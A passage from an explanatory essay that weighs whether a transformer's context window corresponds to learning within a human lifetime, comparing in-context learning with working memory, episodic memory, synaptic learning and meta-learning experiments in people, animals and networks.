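$$-\sum_t \log p_w(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. A model can lower this loss by learning from the earlier tokens, but it can also lower it by already knowing what comes next. Each update also stores some of the sequence's content in the weights. Next-token training therefore has a direct way of replacing what a model learns in context with stored knowledge. In evolution, this replacement has to happen through selection, as in Waddington's flies.

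Midler and Vazquez tried their method on a task that links items to attributes, such as a canary to flying. After 4,000 generations, the selected starting weights were no better at the task than at the beginning. Yet a network with these weights learned it in 148 passes through the data, while a network without the selection took 1,597. Selection had apparently produced a better learner without giving it the answers. On a second task, balancing a pole, the selected network also did no better than an untrained one, although it chose left or right as successful networks did more often than chance.

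The evidence from Midler and Vazquez's preprint is preliminary. eLife published the preprint in August 2026 with an assessment that called the work useful but its evidence incomplete, and the researchers have not yet revised it. In the public reviews, one reviewer asked for a comparison with networks that receive brief training and random noise but no selection. The comparison matters because 4,000 rounds of noise would move the weights far from where they started, and that alone could change how fast a network trains. The same reviewer thought that evolution should prepare a network for a range of tasks rather than one. Another pointed out that the method closely resembles earlier ones, including MAML, which uses gradient descent to find starting weights that do well after a few steps of fine-tuning. As in Shuvaev and colleagues' experiment, the later learning in all these methods changes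 the weights, so they are only indirect models of in-context learning.

### Shared trade-offs and the question of values

Ku and colleagues' results support the first premise of the context-as-lifetime view, that training shapes a learner as evolution does, at least for small networks and suitable data. They claim only that the two systems respond to their environments in similar ways, not that they share a mechanism. The results are weaker evidence for the view as a whole, because any system with a slow, lasting store and a quick, temporary one should use the lasting store for what stays the same and the temporary one for what changes. For example, a person memorises their own address but checks the departure board for a train, and both happen within a lifetime. Chan and colleagues compare a network's weights to the neocortex, which learns gradually from experience, and its context window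 to the hippocampus, which holds recent associations. On that comparison, training is part of a lifetime.

None of these networks had anything like a preference, so the experiments are not evidence about where values form, but they do suggest a hypothesis. Pretraining text comes from people with very different values and often contains cues about who is writing, so a model should learn to infer a writer's values from context. Post-training that rewards the same priorities in every conversation is a stable environment, so it should put those priorities in the weights. Developers could test this by training one model with constant priorities and another with priorities that depend on cues in the prompt, then giving both a conflicting context. They would need to look at the models' choices as well as their statements, because a model could accurately describe the values in its context without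 acting on them.

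## Working memory, episodic memory and synaptic change as human counterparts

Lasting human learning changes synapses, while in-context learning does not change the model's weights. In-context learning could still be the counterpart of learning within a lifetime, since two systems can do the same job by different means, but it remains an open question which kind of human memory a context most resembles.

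*Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin et al., 2026) sets out the usual division of human memory. Sensory memory holds sights and sounds for a moment, and working memory holds what a person is using now. Long-term memory has a declarative part, for facts and events, and a nondeclarative part, for skills and habits. Episodic memory is memory for particular events, such as last Tuesday's dinner. A transformer's context might correspond to working memory, to episodic memory, or to the slow synaptic learning behind skills and general knowledge. These three differ in capacity, duration and ease of access, and in whether the brain later consolidates their contents into a more lasting form.

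### Working memory

A context most resembles working memory in how easily the model can access it. Karpathy gave the example of asking a model about a book. The model gives a roughly correct answer when it relies on its weights, but a much better one when the chapter is in its prompt.

A transformer's context is a poor match for human working memory in capacity and duration, since it can hold far more than a few chunks for much longer than a few seconds. Some researchers have still looked for a human-like limit using the N-back task, in which letters appear one at a time and the participant reports whether each matches the letter N places earlier. *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024) notes that language models, like people, do worse as N increases. Gong and colleagues concluded from such results that GPT-3.5 had a working memory capacity of about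 three.

*Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) disputes this conclusion. Weak models made the errors expected from using a different N. GPT-3.5 tended to start with the right task and drift to another, while strong models performed the right one throughout. Low scores may therefore reflect confusion about the task rather than limited working memory capacity.

Even so, a model may be unable to use everything it has stored. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) tested 15 models on sequences with lures (letters that repeat at the wrong distance), and its title attributes their shared limit to retrieval. This fits Lepori and colleagues' finding that models encoded a hidden grid but struggled to use it. One theory of human working memory also attributes its limits to scarce attention and interference rather than storage. People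 and models may therefore have similar trouble retrieving what they have stored, despite the huge difference in capacity.

Working memory also feeds long-term memory, whereas nothing in a context passes into the weights.

### Learning through activity in the prefrontal cortex

The brain may also learn through activity alone. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) proposed how this could happen. Their theory starts from dopamine, a chemical that signals how far a reward differs from what the animal expected. On the standard account, dopamine strengthens or weakens synapses so that rewarded actions become more likely. Wang and colleagues treat the prefrontal cortex and the regions connected to it as a recurrent network, whose activity feeds back into itself and so carries traces of earlier choices and rewards.

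Over many related tasks, dopamine slowly adjusts the synapses in this network. Eventually the network can learn a new task through its activity while the synapses stay the same. The slow synaptic change is the outer loop, and the fast learning through activity is the inner loop.

Wang and colleagues trained a network on a series of problems with two options, left and right, that gave rewards with different, unknown probabilities. They then fixed its weights and gave it new problems. The network tried both options and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms designed for the purpose. When the two probabilities in training always added up to one, the network learned to exploit this, since a poor result on the left was evidence that the right was more likely to give a reward. In a related task, the network's inner learning rate was orders of magnitude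 higher than the 0.00005 that governed changes to its weights.

They also reproduced a classic experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow. A monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food, and after six trials Harlow replaced both objects. At first the monkeys took several trials to find the right object, but after long practice they needed only one trial with each new pair. The simulated version used images instead of objects. Of the 50 networks, 14 reached the highest level of performance, and their learning curves were much like the monkeys'.

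*Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea in mice rather than simulations. The mice licked one of two spouts for water, and each spout's odds of giving water changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Over many days, the mice got better at using recent rewards to choose a spout. The researchers used light to block an enzyme needed for long-term potentiation in the orbitofrontal cortex, which is part of the prefrontal cortex. Blocking it throughout training slowed this improvement. Blocking it in expert mice had no detectable effect, but silencing the region's activity largely stopped them from using recent rewards.

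This is good evidence that slow learning in the region depends on synaptic change and that fast learning depends on activity. The groups were small, with five mice in each plasticity experiment. Hattori and colleagues point out that their method left other kinds of plasticity intact, including brief changes in how much transmitter a synapse releases. Fast learning may therefore still involve some synaptic change.

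In *Adaptive Behavior with Stable Synapses*, Capone and Falorsi (2024) argue that people and animals sometimes adapt too quickly for synaptic plasticity to explain, for example after one error or a spoken instruction. They built a network that stores "virtual weights" in the activity of some of its units, so it can learn new rhythms from feedback while its real weights stay fixed. This shows that a network with some brain-like features can learn this way, but it doesn't show that brains do.

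In Wang and colleagues' theory, both loops run within one animal's life. This weakens the first premise of the context-as-lifetime view, because processes other than evolution can also shape a learner slowly. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) assigns the outer loop to evolution and the inner loop to learning within a lifetime. However, *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes learning as nested both across and within lifetimes, and *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) cites a scheme with three loops: evolution, learning across tasks, and learning a specific task.

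A language model has only two of these loops, so pretraining could correspond to evolution, to years of learning across tasks, or to a mixture, as Amodei suggested. If in-context learning corresponds to the innermost loop, its counterpart is much less than a lifetime of learning, something like one of Harlow's monkeys learning which object in a single pair is rewarded.

### Episodic memory and induction heads

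Episodic memory matches the capacity of a transformer's context better than working memory does, because people can recall a great many events from their lives. Its retrieval also resembles attention, since a cue brings back something that occurred with it. Ji-An, Benna and colleagues made this comparison precise in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024).

They started from free-recall experiments, in which people study a list of words and then recall them in any order. After recalling one word, people tend to recall another from nearby in the list, more often one that came after it than one that came before. An established model of memory, contextual maintenance and retrieval (CMR), explains both tendencies with a mental state that drifts as each word arrives. If $\mathbf{t}_i$ is the state after word $i$, and $\mathbf{t}_i^{\mathrm{IN}}$ is what the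 word contributes, then

$$\mathbf{t}_i = \rho\,\mathbf{t}_{i-1} + \beta\,\mathbf{t}_i^{\mathrm{IN}}$$

where $\beta$ sets the speed of the drift and $\rho$ keeps the length of $\mathbf{t}_i$ at 1. With $\beta = 0.7$ and unrelated words, $\rho$ is about 0.71. States one word apart then have a similarity of 0.71, states two apart 0.51, and states three apart 0.36. A state that brings back one word is therefore a partial cue for its neighbours. Each word contributes to later states but not to earlier ones, so recalling it favours the words that followed.

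During recall in CMR, the current word retrieves the state in which it occurred before, and that state retrieves the next word. Ji-An and colleagues showed that one kind of induction head works in nearly the same way. A head in an earlier layer finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head uses this position to find the token that came next. The induction circuit described earlier makes the same prediction, but its first head attaches information about "Ilka" to "Vorn" rather than passing on a position.

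The researchers then gave 12 pretrained models repeated sequences of random tokens and fitted CMR to each head's attention. For the 20 strongest induction heads, CMR's average squared error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a simple bell-shaped curve with the same number of adjustable settings. The fitted drift speeds were in a similar range to those of people.

They also switched off the 10% of heads that CMR fitted best and measured how much better the model predicted the 500th token of ordinary text than the 50th. In most models, this advantage shrank more than when they switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads. They warn that other heads may compensate for missing ones, and that the heads CMR fitted best could matter for reasons unrelated to their resemblance to CMR.

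The fit is impressive, but it concerns only retrieval. Any system that predicts sequences would benefit from finding where an item last occurred and checking what came next, so people and transformers could have arrived at similar solutions because they face a similar problem. CMR also updates its state one word at a time, whereas a transformer can receive position information for all its tokens at once. *GENESIS* (2025), a model of human memory, is closer to a transformer in this respect because it stores timing information in the keys of its memories. With this information removed, it no longer recalled lists in order.

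Episodic memory differs from in-context learning more clearly in duration and consolidation. People remember some events for decades, long after a model would have lost a conversation, and the brain also uses these memories to build more general knowledge.

### Fast and slow learning in the brain

Complementary learning systems theory, which McClelland and colleagues proposed in 1995, explains why a brain would need separate systems for events and general knowledge. If a network quickly changes its connections to store one event, it damages other knowledge stored in the same connections. In this theory, the hippocampus stores individual events quickly, in patterns of activity that overlap little, while the neocortex uses overlapping patterns and slowly learns what many events have in common. The brain then replays hippocampal memories, often during sleep, which gradually trains the neocortex.

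The division between the hippocampus and neocortex may be less sharp than this. *Semantic and episodic memories in a predictive coding model of the neocortex* (2025) found that a simulated neocortex could store individual examples without a hippocampus. But the model learned them gradually and could hold only a few, which supports the case for a separate fast system.

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) build on Chan and colleagues' comparison of a transformer's weights and context with two learning systems in the brain. They match pretraining to slow learning in the neocortex, in-context learning to the hippocampus and working memory together, and fine-tuning to consolidation. They also suppose that the human equivalent of pretrained weights forms mostly in early childhood, so pretraining too would correspond to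 learning within a lifetime.

This mapping fits the evidence on speed and storage well, but consolidation happens only if a developer trains the model again. Dorovatas and colleagues argue that a model with fixed weights can't adapt to lasting changes in its surroundings, and they propose occasional weight updates from a long-term store. Without these updates, in-context learning corresponds at most to the fast system, while learning within a human lifetime also involves the slow system and the transfer between the two.

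Long-term synaptic learning is the poorest match for a context in how it works. It takes practice, lasts for years, and produces skills that people often can't put into words, whereas a context takes effect at once, disappears, and can be quoted exactly. Weights resemble synapses more closely on all these points. A supporter of the context-as-lifetime view can reply that the comparison was about the role of learning rather than its mechanism, but then a context would also have to fill the role of long-term synaptic learning, including building up skills and general knowledge.

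Leibo and colleagues apply the distinction to social norms. They propose that explicit rules, such as laws, act through memory and context, while unspoken norms, such as how close to stand to someone, are part of the slow system. This is a theory rather than an experimental finding. If it also holds for values, a person could adopt a stated rule immediately, but most of their character would depend on what the slow system had already learned.

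### The objection from capacity

Amitay withdrew most of the 2022 post partly because of the objection that a genome is far too small to hold what synapses hold. The table compares the sizes in bits. The last two rows are rough estimates that assume a token is one of about 128,000 in Llama 3's vocabulary and a chunk in working memory is one of about 65,000 familiar words.

| Store | Approximate size in bits | Basis |
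|---|---|---|
| Human genome | $10^9$ | Shuvaev and colleagues |
| Connections in the human cortex | at least $10^{15}$ | Shuvaev and colleagues |
| Weights of Llama-3-70B | $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ | 70 billion weights at 16 bits each |
| Keys and values for 128,000 tokens | $3.4 \times 10^{11}$ | 42 gigabytes, from *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* |
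| Text of 128,000 tokens | at most $2.2 \times 10^6$ | 17 bits per token |
| Human working memory | 64 | Finley's four chunks at 16 bits each |

A person's synapses, which change with experience, store about a million times as much information as the inherited genome. In Llama-3-70B, the text of a full context is about 500,000 times smaller than the weights, so the proportions are reversed if the weights are compared to a genome and the context to a lifetime of learning. The proportions look more like those of synapses and working memory, though the match is not exact. By these estimates, synapses hold more than ten trillion times as much as working memory, so a context is much larger relative to the weights than working memory is relative to the synapses.

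The result depends on what one counts. In the conversation with Karpathy, Patel compared the storage that the same model uses for each token it reads. It trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its weights provide

$$\frac{70 \times 10^9 \times 16}{15 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.07 \text{ bits}$$

per training token. A token in the context adds about 320 kilobytes of keys and values, which is 35 million times as much. The arithmetic is correct, and it agrees with the 42 gigabytes in the table. Karpathy "kind of" agreed, and offered it as a reason why knowledge in the weights is hazy and the context is easy to use.

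But these figures measure storage, not information. The software can recompute the keys and values from the text and the weights, so they add no information to those two. If a token carries at most 17 bits, the ratio falls from 35 million to about 230. This difference is still large and fits Karpathy's point about haziness, but the storage figures do not show that a model learns millions of times more from each token in its context.

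Supporters of the context-as-lifetime view can reply that raw counts are misleading for brains too. A genome may determine much more of the brain than its size suggests. Shuvaev and colleagues' experiment with a small network illustrates this possibility. Many synapses may also be redundant, in which case a full list of connections would greatly overstate how much a person has learned.

Both points are reasonable, and they make the factor of a million unreliable. But to support the analogy they would have to reverse the proportions, not just shrink the gap. Compression also can't give a genome facts that evolution never had a chance to select for, such as the many facts about Abraham Lincoln in Llama's weights. A stronger reply is that the relevant measure for learning is how much information a model can readily use. By that measure a context is not small, since the keys and values for a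 million tokens would take up more than twice as much space as Llama's weights.

### The patient H.M.

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed much of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat severe epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison, known to researchers as H.M., could follow a conversation and repeat a short string of digits, but he forgot both once his attention moved elsewhere. He formed almost no lasting memories of new events. He kept most of what he had known before, and his character seemed much the same.

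The psychologist Brenda Milner asked Henry Molaison, a patient with amnesia, to trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days of practice, although each day he did not remember having done it before. So a person can slowly learn a motor skill without the memory system that records events.

H.M.'s case is evidence against equating a context with working memory. His working memory was largely intact, yet he could not have repeated what someone had told him an hour earlier. A model can do so if the statement is still in its context. During a conversation, a context therefore serves some of the functions of the episodic memory that H.M. had lost. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) cites research linking amnesia from damage to this part of the brain with trouble recovering the setting in which things occurred, the process that CMR describes.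 H.M. could still learn skills through practice, but a model without external notes retains none of what it practiced between conversations, because practice does not change its weights.

Comparing synapses to weights explains why H.M. kept his old knowledge and his character after his 1953 operation, and how he still learned to draw in a mirror. The operation removed most of a fast store but left the slow ones able to keep what they had and to learn more. Someone who holds the context-as-lifetime view might describe his memory as a context that stopped growing in 1953, which would explain what he kept but not how he learned mirror drawing.

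H.M. was 27 at the time of the operation, so his character had formed while his hippocampus still worked. His case shows that a settled character can survive for decades with almost no new memories of events. By contrast, any values that a model acquired from a context alone would last only as long as it had access to that text. H.M.'s case can't show whether his character came mostly from genes or from experience, or whether it could have formed without memories of events.

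## Whether in-context learning behaves like human learning

Ji-An and colleagues found that induction heads, like people recalling a list of words, tend to move from one item to the one that followed it. This is a behavioural signature, a regular pattern in how a learner behaves. Other examples are which mistakes are common, which problems are hard and which order of study works best.

Signatures are better evidence than scores about how a learner works. A calculator and a child can both multiply, but only the child makes more mistakes with 7 × 8 than with 5 × 5. How strong the evidence is depends on what else could have produced the pattern. By Bayes' rule, finding a shared signature $s$ multiplies the odds that two learners use the same kind of process by

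$$\frac{P(s \mid \text{same kind of process})}{P(s \mid \text{different processes})}$$

Suppose two learners with the same kind of process would share a pattern 90% of the time. If learners with different processes would share it 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and observing the shared pattern raises the probability that the two have the same kind of process from 50% to only 60%. If learners with different processes would share it 5% of the time, the ratio is 18 and the probability rises to about 95%. Most of the signatures below are closer to the first case, where the evidence is weaker.

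*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* points out that tests designed for people often rest on assumptions that fail for AI systems, which may have memorised the material or found a shortcut.

### Blocked and interleaved study

A teacher can group related examples together (blocking) or mix them up (interleaving). Noh and colleagues showed in 2016 that the better order depends on what people are learning. People learned better with blocking, by 0.47 standard deviations, when a single feature decided which of two categories an item belonged to, and better with interleaving, by 0.33 standard deviations, when the category depended on two features together.

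A common explanation is that people have two learning systems, one that tests explicit rules and one that adjusts slowly through trial and error. In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) asked whether a single transformer could show both effects if it learned from its context as well as by changing its weights.

Their category task has 64 items, each with two features, such as length and orientation. In the rule-like version, one feature determines the category, so short lines might be A and long lines B. In the rotated version, the boundary between the categories runs diagonally, so both features matter. The network is given 32 items with their categories and has to classify the rest. In the blocked order, all the items from one category come before any from the other.

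The second task comes from an experiment by Dekker and colleagues (2022), in which people learned where on a grid each of 25 coloured animals belonged. Colour determined one coordinate and the kind of animal determined the other. Participants studied nine animals, which made up one full row and one full column of the grid, and then had to place the other 16. Of the 58 people who studied the row and column in separate blocks, 47 (81%) could do this, compared with 36 of the 60 (60%) who studied the nine animals in random order.

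Suppose the studied animals include a red elephant at (1, 4), a blue elephant at (3, 4) and a red alligator at (1, 2). The two elephants differ only in the first coordinate, so colour must determine that coordinate, and blue means 3. The two red animals differ only in the second, so alligator means 2. The blue alligator, which the learner has not been shown, belongs at (3, 2). A learner that had only memorised the nine locations could not work this out. Blocking helps because seeing several red animals in a row makes it easy to notice that their first coordinate never changes.

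Russin and colleagues added a version with the grid rotated 45 degrees. If each $(x, y)$ becomes $(x + y,\; y - x + 5)$, for example, the red elephant moves to (5, 8), the blue elephant to (7, 6) and the red alligator to (3, 6). Changing the colour now changes both coordinates. Going from red to blue always adds 2 to the first coordinate and subtracts 2 from the second, which puts the blue alligator at (5, 4), but this regularity is less obvious to a person.

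### Results for weights, context and both

Russin and colleagues first trained new transformers on one task at a time, so that all the learning was in the weights. They then meta-trained other transformers on 12,000 tasks, all rule-like and blocked, and tested them on new tasks with the weights fixed. They also let these meta-trained networks keep updating their weights while learning a new task. In addition, they gave the location task, as text, to two pretrained language models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. The table shows the percentages correct from their preprint, *Curriculum effects and compositionality emerge with in-context learning in neural networks* (2024). "Studied" means accuracy on the study examples and "new" means accuracy on the others.

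| Learner | Rule-like, blocked | Rule-like, interleaved | Rotated, blocked | Rotated, interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Category task** | | | | |
| Weights only (studied) | 50.0 | 100 | 50.0 | 97.9 |
| Context only (new) | 99.1 | 88.9 | 70.9 | 62.8 |
| Both (studied) | — | — | 61.8 | 100 |
| **Location task** | | | | |
| Weights only (studied) | 44.6 | 100 | 50.7 | 100 |
| Context only (new) | 100 | 23.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
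| Both (studied) | — | — | 63.0 | 100 |
| Llama 2, context only (new) | 93.9 | 83.0 | 23.6 | 24.5 |
| GPT-3.5, context only (new) | 96.3 | 78.8 | 0 | 1.3 |

In-weight learning was much better with interleaving in every condition. With blocking, the network retained about half the answers because of catastrophic forgetting of the first block. In-weight learning also failed to place new animals in the location task, even when the network had learned all nine studied ones. With in-context learning, the networks did better with blocking on the rule-like tasks and could place animals they had never seen.

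With both kinds of learning available, a network showed a blocking advantage on rule-like tasks and an interleaving advantage on rotated ones, as people do in the category task. But Russin and colleagues used different measures for the two results: accuracy on new items before any weight changes (the "context only" rows) for the rule-like tasks, and accuracy on studied items after those changes for the rotated ones. They also left out networks that scored below 90% after meta-learning, while the human figures include the people who failed. The numbers of trials in the preprint suggest that only three of ten networks passed in the location task.

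The results for language models are more interesting because nobody had trained them on such tasks. Llama 2's blocking advantage of 11 points is statistically significant. GPT-3.5's advantage is larger, at 17.5 points, but it is based on only 80 answers per condition and is not significant by itself. Both models performed poorly on the rotated grid.

In these experiments, the blocked networks received related examples together both in the context and in successive weight updates. When Russin and colleagues separated the two, blocking in the context helped generalisation, while blocking the updates caused forgetting whenever in-context learning had failed. A transformer can therefore have the better order for each kind of learning at once. People presumably can't, because the experiences they hold in mind also change their synapses.

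### When success in context reduces weight change

The two kinds of learning also affect each other, because errors drive the weight updates. If a network gives the correct answer a probability of $p$, the loss changes with that answer's score (its value before the softmax) at a rate of

$$p - 1$$

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct token's logit is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives that token. When in-context learning has already raised $p$ to 0.99, the gradient is −0.01. When it has failed and $p$ is 0.2, the gradient is −0.8, so the training signal to the weights is 80 times as strong. A network that solves a task from its context therefore stores little of the task in its weights, and does badly when the context is removed.

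Russin and colleagues randomly blocked attention to some of the examples while a network learned. With more blocking, the network generalised less well from its context, learned more slowly and made more errors along the way. But it later retained the studied items better when tested without any context.

People show a similar trade-off. In experiments on learning from rewards, participants learned the correct responses almost immediately when they had only a few items to keep in working memory, and their brain activity showed weaker signals of prediction error. When they had more items, they learned more slowly and showed stronger error signals, but remembered more later.

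Russin and colleagues did not have to train their networks to show this trade-off, so it is better evidence than the blocking advantage. But any system would show it if errors drive its slow learning and a faster process prevents those errors, so we can learn little from the parallel about how the faster process works. The trade-off also depends on weights that keep changing, so a language model in ordinary use, whose weights are fixed, would not show it.

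In people, both sides of the trade-off are part of learning within a lifetime. The 2025 paper compares meta-learning to a participant's development before the experiment, while the preprint leaves open whether meta-learning corresponds to development or evolution.

### Invented instructions and human errors

The blue alligator is a case of compositional generalisation, which means combining familiar parts in a new way. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) compared people and a transformer on a harder version. In their invented language, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" triples the word before it. "Blicket" alternates its neighbours, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue, green, red, green. Learners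 saw 14 instructions with their meanings and had to work out the meanings of ten new ones.

Lake and Baroni trained a transformer with about 1.4 million weights on 100,000 sets of instructions, each with its own grammar, and then fixed the weights. It answered correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% for 25 people. On answers longer than any it had studied, it scored 77.8% and people scored 72.5%. The model and the people also shared two kinds of mistake. One, translating each word as a single circle, as if "fep" were a colour, accounted for 24.4% of people's errors and 56.3% of the model's.

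The shared errors are weak evidence that the network learns as people do, because Lake and Baroni put these errors into the target answers used for training, at about the rate they had observed in people. A version trained only on correct answers predicted people's responses less well. The high accuracy is stronger evidence, since the test grammar was new to the network. It shows that a standard transformer can learn, with fixed weights, to combine new words about as consistently as people do. But the ability did not extend far beyond the training tasks. The same method failed every time on a separate benchmark that required longer sequences than those in training.

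### Learning from wins and losses

People often learn more when an outcome is better than they expected than when it is worse. In *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) tested whether Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, does the same. The prompt described four casinos with two slot machines each and listed what earlier plays had paid. The model chose a machine, and the researchers added the result to the list before asking again.

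They then fitted a standard psychological model to its choices. If $V$ is the amount a player expects from a machine and $r$ is what the machine pays, the new expectation is

$$V + \alpha^{+}(r - V) \quad \text{or} \quad V + \alpha^{-}(r - V)$$

with $\alpha^{+}$ for pleasant surprises and $\alpha^{-}$ for disappointments. For Claude, $\alpha^{+}$ was 0.87 and $\alpha^{-}$ was 0.10. Suppose that a machine pays 50 cents half the time and the player correctly expects 25. A win raises the expectation to about 47 cents, whereas a loss lowers it only to 22.5. After many plays it would average about 45 cents, far too high. People in a matching experiment had a weaker bias in the same direction.

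Two variations of the task produced effects that earlier experiments had found in people. When the prompt also included what the other machine would have paid, Claude learned more from bad news about that machine than from good news. When the prompt described someone else as the player, the bias disappeared.

Later comparisons have also found clear differences. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) gave several models the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks and must learn which ones pay off in the long run. All the models did significantly better than people and preferred different decks. The fitted parameters implied that the models learned faster, responded more strongly to the size of an outcome and chose more predictably. All except the GPT model also reacted more strongly to losses than people did.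 So the similarities Schubert and colleagues found do not extend to every task of this kind, although the two experiments used different models and fitted different equations.

### People and transformers with the same training

Most of these comparisons give people and networks the same test after very different preparation. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, also matched the training. They taught 530 people and a set of transformers to respond to the last item of a sequence by following a rule. Some groups trained on varied examples and others on repeated ones. They measured in-context learning by whether learners could apply the rule to new items, and in-weight learning by whether learners could recall old ones.

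In both people and transformers, variety favoured in-context learning and repetition favoured in-weight learning. A balanced mixture supported both, much as Chan and colleagues had found for transformers with a few common characters and many rare ones. One difference was that people did better when the varied examples came early in training, while transformers gained nothing from this order, according to the preprint, *Do humans learn like transformer networks?*

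This is strong evidence that people and transformers share a sensitivity to training data, because the researchers changed the data for both. But it fits the view that training corresponds to a human lifetime better than the rival view that it corresponds to evolution, because the human counterpart of training here was practice by living people.

In-weight learning also resembles human learning in some ways, so such similarities do not single out in-context learning as the counterpart of human learning. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues taught people and networks two tasks in sequence, then retested them on the first. When the second task resembled the first, both learned it more easily but then did worse on the first. *Comparing supervised learning dynamics* (2024), however, found that image networks first learned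 things specific to their training pictures and only later generalised, whereas people generalised from the start.

### Training data and imitation as explanations

A human-like pattern in a network's learning may simply reflect its training data. Russin and colleagues say that their small networks had a blocking advantage because all their meta-learning tasks were blocked. When they trained networks on rotated location tasks instead, the pattern reversed, and the networks did well on the rotated grid, with a blocking advantage there, and badly on the ordinary one. The apparent preference for simple rules therefore came from familiarity with those rules.

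This explanation is less damaging for pretrained language models, because nobody arranged their training text to produce a blocking advantage. Russin and colleagues suggest that the advantage arises because writers tend to put related examples next to each other. People's own blocking advantage may also come partly from experience, though Russin and colleagues expect brain structure to matter as well.

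*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) offers some support for the idea that in-context learning resembles human learning because both are shaped by similar experience. The researchers used a language model to generate category problems, checked that these resembled real-world ones, and trained another model on them. On a classic set of category tasks, the order of difficulty was the same for the trained model as for people. The similarity may therefore come from an environment that people and models share, which would make it real but would not show that they process examples in the same way. Because a language model generated the problems, some human habits may also have entered them through its training text.

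The other deflationary explanation is imitation. A language model has read textbooks, gamblers' stories and psychology papers, so it may predict what a human learner would do next without learning in a similar way. Schubert and colleagues found evidence that imitation isn't the whole explanation. They trained small transformers, without any human text, to earn as much as possible in the same choice tasks, and found the same three patterns: the bias towards good news, its reversal for the option not chosen, and its absence when the agent had no choice. The Iowa results are also evidence against imitation, since a model that copied people should have made their mistakes. But post-training may have taught those models to give better answers than people do, and Claude could still have acquired the bias by imitation even though other networks acquired it another way.

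The same small transformers weaken the case for a shared mechanism. If training for reward alone produces the bias, the bias is probably a good strategy in these tasks, since a player who discounts an occasional loss will stay with a machine that usually pays. Very different learners could learn this strategy, so finding it in both people and Claude is weak evidence that they work alike.

### Experiments that could separate these explanations

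Researchers could test where the blocking advantage comes from by pretraining language models on different versions of the same text. One version would scatter related examples that writers had placed together. Another would keep the original order but remove accounts of people learning, including psychology experiments. If the advantage depends on how examples are arranged in the pretraining text, it should shrink in the first model and survive in the second. If it comes from imitating descriptions of learners, the opposite should happen.

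Neither result would settle whether people and models share a mechanism, because both could have learned from experience to process examples the same way. Blocking may help people because they can hold only a few examples in working memory, and neighbouring ones are the easiest to compare. A transformer can attend to all nine coloured animals whatever order they appear in. Researchers could test whether this difference matters by keeping all nine in view while people solve the location task, as Lake and Baroni did with their study instructions. If the blocking advantage then disappears in people but remains in language models, the two have it for different reasons.

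If it remains in both, the next test should be one whose human result is not yet in any training text. For instance, Dekker and colleagues did not test people on a rotated grid. Russin and colleagues predict that people would learn it better with interleaving. Their other result suggests that people with long practice on rotated grids would learn new ones better with blocking. If people and models matched on the effect of long practice, imitation would be a harder explanation to defend, and it would mean that practice changes both in the same way.

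## Learning a new skill in a context window and in childhood

Most children can speak a language, read and do arithmetic by the age of ten, and none of these skills is encoded in the genome. The third premise of the context-as-lifetime view requires that a context give a model skills that its training did not. A skill is new to a model if the model cannot retrieve it from its weights.

Let $s(C)$ be a model's score on a task with some material $C$ in its context, and $s(\varnothing)$ its score without the material. The gain is

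$$G = s(C) - s(\varnothing)$$

If the skill is novel and the model learns it, $s(\varnothing)$ should be close to the score for guessing and $G$ should be large. But a model could meet both conditions without learning much. It may do badly at first because it misunderstands the task, and the material may then help only by letting it recognize the task.

Outsiders usually can't search a model's training text to check whether it included the skill. A test that was new when it appeared may not stay new, because later models can train on copies of it. *SIEVE* (2026), which uses the first of the two tests below, leaves out sample questions to avoid leaking them. Most new skills also consist partly of old ones, as when a Spanish speaker learns Portuguese. Novelty is therefore a matter of degree, and researchers need to know which parts of the material produced the gain.

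### Kalamang from one grammar book

Kalamang is a recently documented language with virtually no presence on the web, according to *Cartridges* (2025). Tanzer and colleagues used it for a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book. A model receives a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations, and then has to translate new sentences.

The grammar is a 500-page description written for linguists. In one of its examples, *bal* means "dog", *sor* means "fish", and the ending *=at* marks the fish as the thing eaten. The verb *na*, "consume", comes after *sor*. To translate "the dog ate the fish", a learner needs these words and the rules for the ending and word order.

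Tanzer and colleagues compared the models with a human who was not fluent in Kalamang, but this comparison is a rough guide at best. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, point out that this person may have learned from the test sentences while translating them. Google's Gemini team later asked a judge who was also not fluent to rate the models' translations alongside the judge's own, which could have biased the ratings. The test also had only 50 sentences in each direction, all short and easy.

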